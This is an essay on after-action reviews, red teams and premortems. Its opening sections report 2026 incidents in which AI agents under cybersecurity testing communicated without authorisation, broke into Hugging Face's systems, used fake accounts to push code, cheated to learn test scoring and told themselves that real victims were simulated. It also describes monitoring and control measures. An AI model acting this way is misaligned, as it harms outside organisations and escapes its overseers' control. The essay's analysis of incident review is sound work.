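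### The incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests at OpenAI and at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) went beyond their assigned tasks and acted against real organisations and people. In OpenAI's case the main victim was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reviews that followed were mostly written investigations by specialists, so they resembled the NTSB's crash reports more than a platoon's discussion. The organisations may also have held such discussions, which outsiders would not see. The Army's questions are still a reasonable way to judge the published reviews.

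OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and publicly disclosed its part in the attack two days later. On 29 July it agreed terms for an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August. The three had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited them back twice. They spent six days there in total and substantially revised their report.

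OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent records, including the models' unedited reasoning, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. But they could not question the model behind roughly 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading. The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. The model they mainly used had played a small part in the incident, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR warned that this may have made the account too charitable. The Army's trainers had used lasers and replays to establish what had happened,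 but the investigators could not settle that question even with a nearly complete record.

METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated without authorisation and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. It also concluded that the test had contributed, because many of its tasks were impossible, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. METR was answering seven questions it had agreed with OpenAI in advance. Six were about the agents, and the seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was about the test. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how good OpenAI's own investigation was and what changes OpenAI planned to make.

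OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR wrote that, apart from the places it marked, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. When the report appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader argued that no other industry would call it independent, and asked for the kind of access the NTSB has. Another was glad to have more than the company's own version. Air-crash investigators don't depend on an airline's invitation, but METR's staff knew that companies might stop inviting outsiders if the experience was unpleasant. METR acknowledged that this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and editing.

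### What OpenAI found out about itself

OpenAI published its own account on the same day, and most of what outsiders know about the decisions its staff made comes from there. The company's technical report gives roughly this sequence:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent communicating with others and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed.
- On 27 June, a security alert went off. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and saw the unauthorised communication again. The on-call staff advised that they did not have to stop the test.
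- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained control of an internal system. They shut it down and closed the gaps they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July.
- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know how significant the communication between agents was. Yet one team had seen it in May, and responders had seen it again eight days before the incident. The engineers who worried about Columbia's wing asked for pictures and had their request turned down, whereas at OpenAI the information seems not to have reached the people who were deciding whether to restart.

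A good after-action review would spend longest on the reasons for this, but OpenAI left them for later. It wrote that the technical report concentrated on technical lessons and that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Its wording also suggests that the matter wasn't settled. OpenAI wrote in the blog post that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in the technical report that they "could have".

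Readers may have reason to be cautious about the company's account. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that same week. The Army's review works because nobody is punished for what they say in it. A company that writes for prosecutors as well as the public has an incentive to describe faults in its systems more fully than decisions by its staff.

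Even so, OpenAI made substantial changes. It paused part of its training of new models, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning during tests and training that involve tools. When the monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, responders have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI also plans to specify who decides whether to stop a run and who approves a restart.

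The 30-minute rule is probably the best of these. On 27 June the test went on because nobody thought they had to stop it. Under the new rule, the test stops unless somebody can show that it is safe to continue, which is how NASA was supposed to treat a launch. The rule depends on the alert going off. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. But it had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they ought to catch it, and it is harder to say whether they would catch a different one.

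### The two reviews at the AI Security Institute

AISI's incident began on 25 July, but its security team didn't notice until 28 July, when a general alarm flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour, staff had ended all the test runs and isolated the machines involved. AISI published its first review on 4 August, a week after the discovery. Its own staff checked all 122 runs of the test, using automated scans and expert reading, and found unauthorised actions in ten. Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, took nearly all of these actions. The reviewers found no evidence of real-world harm.

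AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) is unusually direct about the institute's own choices. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to measure what they could really do. It had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models, but wrote that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Its staff had no monitoring designed to watch the test while it ran. They had also misconfigured some runs, so the agent believed it could not solve the task by legitimate means.

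This looks like a small version of the strategy review that keeps being put off. AISI did not blame the pace of its work, so the connection is only plausible.

AISI also examined what had gone right, as Ellis and Davidi's soldiers did. People outside the institute had become suspicious and stopped the most serious attempt, but AISI took little comfort from this because technical barriers should have stopped it. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It also began to introduce live monitoring and extra checks that tasks are solvable, and to audit its earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

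Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praises the speed and thoroughness of the report, but asks why AISI was running such a test, without better controls, four days after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. Four days is not long, and OpenAI's full account was still a month away, but the basic lesson was already public, and somebody at the institute could have asked whether the same thing might happen there. Armies try to pass lessons between units for this reason, and doing so may be the easiest way for organisations that run similar tests to learn.

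The second review, published by AISI (2026) on 23 October, examined the model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test as a simulation. They found that the model often persuaded itself, on poor grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even when the model appears to believe that nothing in the test is real.

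### Anthropic's assessments

Anthropic's alignment team published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. It examined the nine runs, out of 43, in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models might have been better trained, or they might have been better at recognising a test. The first explanation would be much more reassuring, especially for the company that trained them. If there had been only one review, readers might have taken its explanation as settled.

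Anthropic had other incidents to review. On 30 July it had reported three cases in which its models gained access to real systems during tests, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff collecting transcripts to share with METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The prospect of an outside review had improved the answer to the first question, what happened, before METR had reviewed anything.

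Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It describes improvements to containment and monitoring, and new practices for the outside organisations that run tests. In the cases Anthropic itself had found, a mistake in a partner's test setup had connected models to the internet after they were told they had no access.

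### Decisions or models

The investigators of flight 173 wrote mainly about the crew, because the landing gear problem didn't explain why a plane with working fuel gauges ran out of fuel. The 2026 reviews of AI agent incidents differ in how far they looked beyond the technical fault to what the people involved did.

| Review | Investigators | Time from discovery to publication | The organisation's own decisions |
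|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Three outsiders | 38 days | Mostly out of scope |
| OpenAI | Own staff, with outside security advisers | 38 days | In part, with more review to come |
| AISI, August | Own staff | 7 days | Internet access, monitoring, test design |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | Own researchers | 87 days | Focus on the model |
| Anthropic, October | Own alignment team | 87 days | Focus on the model |

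The outsiders studied the models, and the public learned about the organisations' decisions only from the organisations themselves. This is awkward because an organisation is least independent when it reviews its own decisions. AISI's first review suggests that an organisation can still be candid, at least if it is a public body that sells nothing. AISI and Anthropic both planned further reviews by METR, which could go further if the terms allow it.

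Outsiders' interests may also be part of the reason. Shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, METR proposed that companies log incidents of this kind and investigate the worst in depth, ideally with independent researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the central questions as what motives lay behind a model's behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. Answering these questions is important, and the finding that a model can persuade itself that its victims are not real should affect how every evaluator designs tests. But the answers would not explain the advice of 27 June.

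An Army trainer would hold an hour-long meeting with the on-call staff, the team that had seen the behaviour in May and the people who restarted the tests. He would ask what each of them knew that day, who they thought was allowed to stop a run, and what they expected to lose by stopping one. They could answer within days, before they learned the outcome, and without anyone reading 1,300 transcripts. He could also ask how the staff had known that a few other alerts were harmless, because the next person on call will have to distinguish harmless alerts from real ones.

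## Red teams: Israel's devil's advocate office from 1973 to 2023

A red team attacks a plan or an assessment while people can still change it, whereas an after-action review comes too late for that. The name dates from the Cold War, when red meant the Soviet side. The older term is devil's advocate, after a Catholic official who argued against candidates for sainthood. Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza (2023), in *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate"), note that the Church kept the post for almost 400 years. Their book is a history of the best-known modern version, an office in Israeli military intelligence.

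### The conception

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel. Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, had plenty of information about the armies gathering on both borders. But its analysts assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft and missiles to strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis came to call this "the conception". It was a reasonable view. That spring the army had made expensive preparations for an Egyptian attack that never came. The analysts who had played down the danger had been right, so by October they had even more reason to trust their judgement.

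Prime Minister Golda Meir appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the head of the Supreme Court. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes the results. The army's regional commands began to write analyses that competed with Aman's, and the Mossad, the Shin Bet security service and the foreign ministry set up their own analysis departments. The commission also wanted the prime minister to have an intelligence adviser who would oversee all the agencies, but this proposal had almost no effect. The agencies made it known that they would isolate anyone who took the job, and prime ministers preferred to deal with the agencies directly.

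Aman also created an office to argue against its own assessments. Israelis often call it Ipcha Mistabra, a Talmudic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely".

### A licence to disagree

The office's staff read what Aman's analysts produce and write papers arguing against it. They also write about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment considers unlikely. Their memos go to the head of Aman and to all major decision-makers, so the analysts they criticise cannot block them. Kuperwasser described the staff as highly experienced officers with a reputation for original thinking, whom the analysts respected. He ran the research division, the office's main target, for five years until 2006, so he knew the office well but was also describing his own organisation.

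Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo disputing their own department's conclusions, and senior officers were not supposed to hold it against them. Few analysts wrote one. Kuperwasser suggested that official assessments might already include their views, but fear for their careers could also explain the low number.

A red team could hardly have a stronger formal position than this. But INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, Kobi Michael's review of the book by Sternberg and his two coauthors, who had access to internal documents, describes five decades of ups and downs that depended largely on who was running Aman. The office was more effective when the head of Aman trusted the head of the office. One Aman chief, Tamir Hayman, turned it into a civilian body. Its job of criticising analysts' work strained relations with them, which made it harder for its staff to stay involved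 in everyday discussions and react in time. The office was also tiny compared with Aman, and the gap grew as Aman collected more data.

Many assessments were also too vague to challenge. If a paper mixes several arguments without making clear how firmly its writers hold each one, a critic has nothing definite to refute.

Sternberg and his coauthors judge the office by whether it makes analysts compete over how to interpret events and spell out their assumptions, not by how often its dissents prove correct. This seems fair, since a good challenge may only confirm a sound assessment, but it means the office could fail for years without anyone noticing.

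### September 2023

By 2023 Israel had a new conception. Israel assumed that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, preferred governing and modest economic growth to a war it would lose. *Israeli Intelligence Was Caught Off Guard*, an early academic analysis, describes a second assumption, that Israel's agencies would give early warning if Hamas did decide to attack. On 7 October Hamas fighters crossed into southern Israel, killed more than a thousand people and took more than 200 hostages.

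The head of the devil's advocate office had disagreed with the first assumption, according to a letter that the officer, whose name is not public, wrote on 3 December. The television station Channel 12 reported on the letter, and The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* gives the details. The officer had argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and Hamas's rival, the Palestinian Authority, was showing signs of recovery. The officer put this in writing on 21 and 26 September, and also presented it at military intelligence's annual strategic assessment session on 26 September and at a weekly discussion before the head of Aman on 27 September.

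The notes went against the official view, but they were general. The published passages give no date or place, and a "confrontation" could have meant a few days of rocket fire, which Israel had been through many times. More junior people had much more specific evidence. A sergeant in Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence, wrote in an email that Hamas already had forces trained to carry out an attack plan called Jericho Wall (Hanauer and Connell, 2024, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*). A lieutenant colonel responded that the sergeant's warnings sounded imaginary.

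Some of this is much better documented than the rest:

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Junior analysts and border observers reported that Hamas was preparing a large attack | Leaked emails and several first-hand accounts |
| The head of the office warned four times in September | The officer's own letter, written after the attack |
| The two notes went to all senior military and political decision-makers | The same letter |
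| Senior people read the notes, considered them and rejected them | Not established; the published passages cover who received the notes, not who read them |
| Egypt warned Prime Minister Netanyahu that something big was coming | Egyptian officials' account, which Netanyahu's office denied |

The officer wrote the letter when everyone in Israeli intelligence had a reason to show that they had seen the attack coming. But anyone with access to the two notes could check the letter, so inventing them would have been foolish. The four warnings probably happened much as the officer described. It is harder to find out what their readers made of them. Hanauer and Connell noted in September 2024 that the prime minister had refused to set up an independent inquiry like Agranat's. The army published a review in February 2025, but it was reviewing its own work.

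### Why the warnings changed nothing

Hanauer and Connell mainly blame leaders. Civilian leaders ranked Iran, Hezbollah and violence in the West Bank above Hamas, so the agencies moved resources away from Gaza. Senior officers then dismissed reports that contradicted what they already believed. Hanauer and Connell describe a rigid hierarchy in which officers stifled dissent, especially from young women who watched the border. In 2007, Kuperwasser had described a culture of openness at Aman. Aman may have become less open over the next sixteen years, or its senior officers may always have thought it more open than it was.

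Jones and Pinfold, in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, put more weight on politics. In their view, the agencies deferred to the assumptions and priorities of the prime minister's office. If they are right, a better memo from inside Aman would have made little difference.

Part of the problem may also lie in having an office whose job is to disagree. Suppose that in any month the chance of a war is 1%, and that the office sends a warning in 80% of the months when war is coming and in 20% of the quiet ones (these numbers are invented). After a warning, the chance of war that month is

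(0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.039

or about 4%. If the office sent a warning every month because that was its job, the chance would stay at 1% and readers would lose nothing by throwing the memos away. No government calls up its reserves over a 4% chance. But it is four times the usual risk, and it would justify cheap precautions, such as leaving more soldiers on the border over a holiday. It would also justify asking the people who watched Hamas train whether they had noticed anything.

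That question might have brought together the warnings of the head of the office, who had readers and an argument about regional politics, and the sergeant, who had the evidence but could not get senior officers to take it seriously. According to the security publication The Cipher Brief, a former head of the office holds that a strategic warning has to draw on every kind of source rather than a selection of raw reports. The publication adds that a credible analysis also has to go through criticism and mark its gaps and alternative readings. Staff had instead passed around single reports with little context, which were easy to dismiss one at a time.

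Israel has repeatedly reviewed its intelligence agencies after failures like this. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?*, finds that governments adopted some of the recommendations but never deeply reformed the system, because the institutions resisted and politicians did not insist. Army officers still lead the work of warning the government about war, as they did in 1973. Roll also thinks the same institutions deserve credit for remarkable operations since late 2023.

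### The refloated fleet

The American military has also had trouble with red teams. In the summer of 2002 it held Millennium Challenge, a war game that combined simulations with live troops, involved about 13,500 people and cost around $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the red side, which played a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the blue side could not intercept them. Early in the game he attacked the blue fleet with a mass of cruise missiles and small boats, and sank sixteen simulated ships, including an aircraft carrier.

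The organisers refloated the fleet and carried on. They also made the red side switch on its air-defence radars where blue could destroy them, and restricted its attacks on arriving troops. Van Riper gave up command of the red side in protest.

The organisers had a decent argument for restarting. Thousands of real soldiers were available for about three weeks, and sending them home after a few days would have wasted most of the exercise. The constraints on red are harder to defend, because the exercise was supposed to test new ideas about fighting against an enemy who was free to do as he liked. The command that ran it later acknowledged in its report that it had restricted red until blue's victory was scripted. By the time Van Riper attacked, the military had invested so much in the exercise and the ideas behind it that it could no longer use a defeat.

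Two years later the US Army founded the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, a school for red teams, at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Its longest course lasted about eighteen weeks. Officers learned to list and test the assumptions behind a plan, to describe a situation as an opponent or a local population would see it, and to run meetings so that rank mattered less. For example, people wrote down their ideas before anyone spoke, or commented on a plan anonymously. Graduates then joined the staffs of ordinary units, where they depended on the goodwill of the commander whose plans they criticised. The Army closed the school in the early 2020s. The evidence that its graduates improved plans seems to be mostly anecdotal.

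### Assigned and sincere dissent

Experiments give some reason to think that a devil's advocate helps. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis pooled laboratory studies in which people made a business decision or a prediction with the help of an expert's recommendation. Those who also received a devil's advocate's critique of it generally did better than those who had only the recommendation. Dialectical inquiry, a more elaborate technique in which someone builds a complete counter-plan on opposite assumptions, showed no clear advantage over the critique or the recommendation alone. The participants' careers did not depend on the plan, so they probably found criticism easier to accept than people in a real organisation do.

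Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested in 2001 whether a dissenter's sincerity matters. Small groups discussed a compensation case with one member who either sincerely held a minority view or was assigned to argue for it as devil's advocate. Sincere dissenters led the others to more and better solutions than devil's advocates did, even when the devil's advocates believed what they argued. In a related experiment, an assigned dissenter mostly led people to think of further reasons for what they already believed. Perhaps people who know that a colleague is playing a role can treat the dissent as a performance and still feel that they have considered the other side.

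The two sets of results are reasonably consistent. An assigned critic seems to be better than none, and a critic who sincerely disagrees seems to be better still. So an organisation that wants a red team should first look for people who already think the plan is wrong, and give them the time and evidence to make their case.

American intelligence agencies tried to institutionalise devil's advocacy in the mid-1970s, after the 1973 war, as Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil’s Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, recounts. It later became one of a family of structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for checking an analyst's reasoning. In 2018 Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock pointed out that hardly anyone had tested whether these techniques made assessments more accurate. They had two specific worries. A technique that reduces overconfidence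 may overshoot and produce underconfidence, which in a warning office would mean false alarms. And breaking a problem into parts may add noise, because analysts make more separate judgments and each has its own scatter. (This is also a challenge to the mediating assessments protocol, though hiring interviews do seem to gain from it.)

### What a red team needs

A red team first needs independence, because someone who can lose a posting or a contract over a criticism will tend to soften it. It also needs access to the evidence and to the person who decides. These requirements conflict, because outsiders can speak freely but know little, while insiders have to keep working with the people they criticise. The Israeli office was an unusually good compromise, but it still relied on the trust of Aman's chief.

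Timing matters just as much. Van Riper attacked after the military had committed itself to the exercise, and the notes of September 2023 came after the agencies had allocated their resources based on the assumption about Hamas.

Of the four conditions, organisations most often leave out the duty to answer. The recipients of the two notes apparently did not have to write back. A short reply stating why they disagreed, and what they would expect to see if they were wrong, might have led somebody to look at the sergeant's evidence. The airlines' rule about a captain who ignores two challenges works on the same principle. The four conditions are best treated as sensible guesses, because they come from a few famous failures and some laboratory work, and no experiment has tested them together.

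### Attacking a model and attacking a strategy

When AI companies talk about red-teaming, they usually mean testing a model. Testers try to get it to help with a weapon, reveal private data or sabotage a piece of work, and the company then fixes the faults they find. Testers can repeat these tests and count the failures. But a company could fix every fault they found and still have a bad strategy. Red-teaming the strategy means asking whether the company should be building the model at all, or whether its plan for controlling the next one will work.

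The risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little danger fall in between, and METR has critically reviewed several of them. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), came out with an internal and an external review. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts with METR, which agreed with the report's conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR reviewed two successive versions of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) was more critical of another report, on the danger of AI automating research, and wrote that it did not adequately support its conclusion.

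METR also reviewed Anthropic's planned revision of that report, and still had some objections in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR objected that Anthropic had relied partly on a survey, although METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic was not obliged to revise the report, but a written criticism, a revision and a second criticism come closer to a duty to answer than anything the Israeli office had.

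### The reviews of October and November 2026

Anthropic published its next report in August. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. They also doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. The reason the risk was low matters for the next decision, because safety that comes from a model's limits disappears as models improve.

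The terms did little to protect METR's independence, since Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments and kept its conclusions. The reviewers also had limited access. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. The review appeared three months after the date it covered.

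METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It published that assessment on 5 November, along with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models had posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

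Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just under two, and it described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. An outsider with access only to the public report could not have found this.

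But readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors move faster, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR did have the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This arrangement is useful, and the Israeli public would have welcomed a similar one.

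Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude is the company's own model and has a good deal of access but hardly any independence.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace in its offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto over their conclusions. This removes the worst of the terms under which METR wrote its October review. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded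 assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the idea to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check on the company, because it is too small and has authority only as long as Anthropic allows, whereas a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

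The criticism of METR's authority is right, and changing the law would be the obvious remedy. The ties are also a fair worry, since people can soften a report about friends without meaning to. But METR has published unwelcome conclusions about Anthropic several times, so its work still has value.

Being inside a company could help evaluators most with timing, because they can hear about a planned training run before it starts and object while it is still easy to change. But neither arrangement, as announced, gives evaluators the power to delay a release or requires anyone to answer them in writing.

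Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the OpenAI incident, sees a more basic difficulty. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Israel's devil's advocates had the same trouble with vague assessments. A company that wanted a useful red team could begin by writing down what it expects its next model cannot do, so that somebody could prove it wrong.

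### Criticism of the strategy itself

METR mostly asks about particular models and reports, while criticism of a company's whole strategy tends to come from people nobody has hired. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, published a list of Anthropic's actions that seemed hard to reconcile with its concern about safety. The list included deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied publicly and at length, and Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled some matters better, listed costly things it had done for safety, and defended the idea that a company at the frontier can raise standards for the whole industry. Calvin was completely independent and got a substantive answer, but he had no inside access, and Anthropic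 had committed to the strategy years earlier.

AI safety organisations rarely pay people to criticise their thinking. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, awarded $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Several winners argued that the danger was smaller than many people in the field believed. They were sincere dissenters, the kind who did best in Nemeth's experiments. However, the prizes did not commit the funder to changing any grants.

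An earlier contest came closer to imposing a duty to answer. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund published its own probabilities for similar questions and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who persuaded it to change them enough, so its staff would have had to say whether they had changed their minds. The contest covered the fund's beliefs about AI but not its source of money, and the fund collapsed less than two months later when the cryptocurrency exchange that paid for it went bankrupt.

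## The premortem and the experiments behind it

In a premortem, the people who made a plan assume that it has already failed, and each of them writes down why. They can name any part of the plan as the cause, including who pays for it. Perhaps nobody at the FTX Future Fund would have suggested that their donor had gone bankrupt, but a premortem would at least have given them a chance to.

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem and popularised it in a short magazine article, *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Klein contrasts it with an ordinary critique, in which a leader asks the team what might go wrong. In a premortem, the leader announces that the project has failed and asks the team why.

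### One small project, step by step

Suppose that five evaluators will have three weeks with a new AI model, and have promised its developer a report two days before the release. Their premortem might go like this (the team and its troubles are invented):

1. Brief the plan. The leader goes through it with everyone who will do the work: a week to set up, a week to run four tests and a week to write. Nobody has started yet, so changes are still cheap.
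2. Declare it failed. The leader says that the model came out a month ago and the report was a disaster. Nobody gets to argue that this won't happen.
3. Write alone. For several minutes everyone silently lists every reason they can think of, especially the impolite ones. One evaluator writes that access came four days late. Another writes that the developer changed the model in the second week, so the results described a version that nobody released. The most junior writes that only the leader knew how to run the hardest test, and the leader was always in meetings.
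4. Share one at a time. The leader reads out one reason, and then each person in turn adds a new one until the lists run out. It is usually a bad idea for the boss to speak first, but here the others' reasons are already on paper.
5. Revise the plan. The team drops the least useful test, trains a second person on the hardest one, and asks the developer to move the deadline if access is late. It can't stop the developer changing the model, so it sets aside a day to repeat a few tasks on the final version.
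6. Revisit the list. Halfway through, the team spends ten minutes checking whether any of the failures has begun.

Klein's description stops at the fifth step, though he says the exercise makes a team quicker to notice early signs of trouble. Collins, in *The premortem*, recommends returning to the list throughout the project. This is probably the step a team will skip under sustained urgency.

In one of Klein's cases, a team was preparing software to help the military plan air campaigns. A member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting said in the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In another case, a senior executive raised a deadline that nobody had mentioned in a 90-minute meeting. Klein chose these stories to recommend the method, so they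 aren't evidence of how often a premortem finds anything so useful.

A larger record comes from the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017) reviews 39 premortems held there over almost eight years. (EFCOG is a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy.) The facilitator describes a failure so bad that former teammates avoid each other's eyes in the street. People then write down risks in silence for up to 20 minutes. As they read out their risks, someone puts each one on the wall with space underneath for a response, and the team fills in the responses together. The sessions took about three hours on average, and each produced between 11 and 60 risks, for a total of 1,232.

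Premortems produced 74% of the risks on the projects' final lists, and later reviews that went through each project part by part produced the other 26%. EFCOG took this as evidence that premortems work very well, but the premortems came first, when the obvious risks had not yet been listed. The split might have been quite different in the opposite order. These figures also count only the risks listed, not the problems the projects avoided. Still, three hours is a small part of a project that will last for years.

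### Where the 30% comes from

People who recommend premortems often say that research has shown a 30% improvement. The figure comes from a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, the only study that Klein's article cites. As Collins explains, the researchers asked some people to imagine that an event had certainly happened and others to consider that it might happen, then counted the reasons they gave for it. Those who treated the event as certain gave about 30% more reasons, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

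In the magazine article, this became a 30% increase in "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". The word "correctly" makes the claim much stronger, and a study that only counts reasons can't support it. Suppose people gave ten reasons for an event that might happen, four of them right, and about thirteen for one that had happened. If the three extra reasons are all wrong, people have identified no more causes than before, and the share of correct reasons has fallen from 40% to 31%. If all three are right, the number of correct reasons has risen by 75%.

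EFCOG attached Klein's article to its report and reworded his claim, writing that the exercise raises the ability to identify risks by up to 30%. Anyone who copied Klein in good faith could have written the same, because he had already treated a longer list as a greater ability.

A longer list of reasons can be useful even if most of the extra ones are wrong, provided that somebody sorts through it afterwards. If one extra reason led the evaluation team to train a second person, it could easily justify considering ten others that proved useless. The 1989 experiment did not test this argument for trying the exercise.

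### Confidence and blame

*Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) was the first direct test. It compared five ways of judging a plan, using 178 university students and a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins, students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons, or only cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

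Lowering a team's confidence helps only if the team is overconfident. If a team gives its plan a 90% chance of success and the true figure is 60%, dropping to 70% makes its estimate more accurate. A team that is already too pessimistic would become less accurate, and might give up on a decent plan. There are also quicker ways to lower confidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. The premortem therefore needs to offer something more, and the obvious candidate is a list of things to fix.

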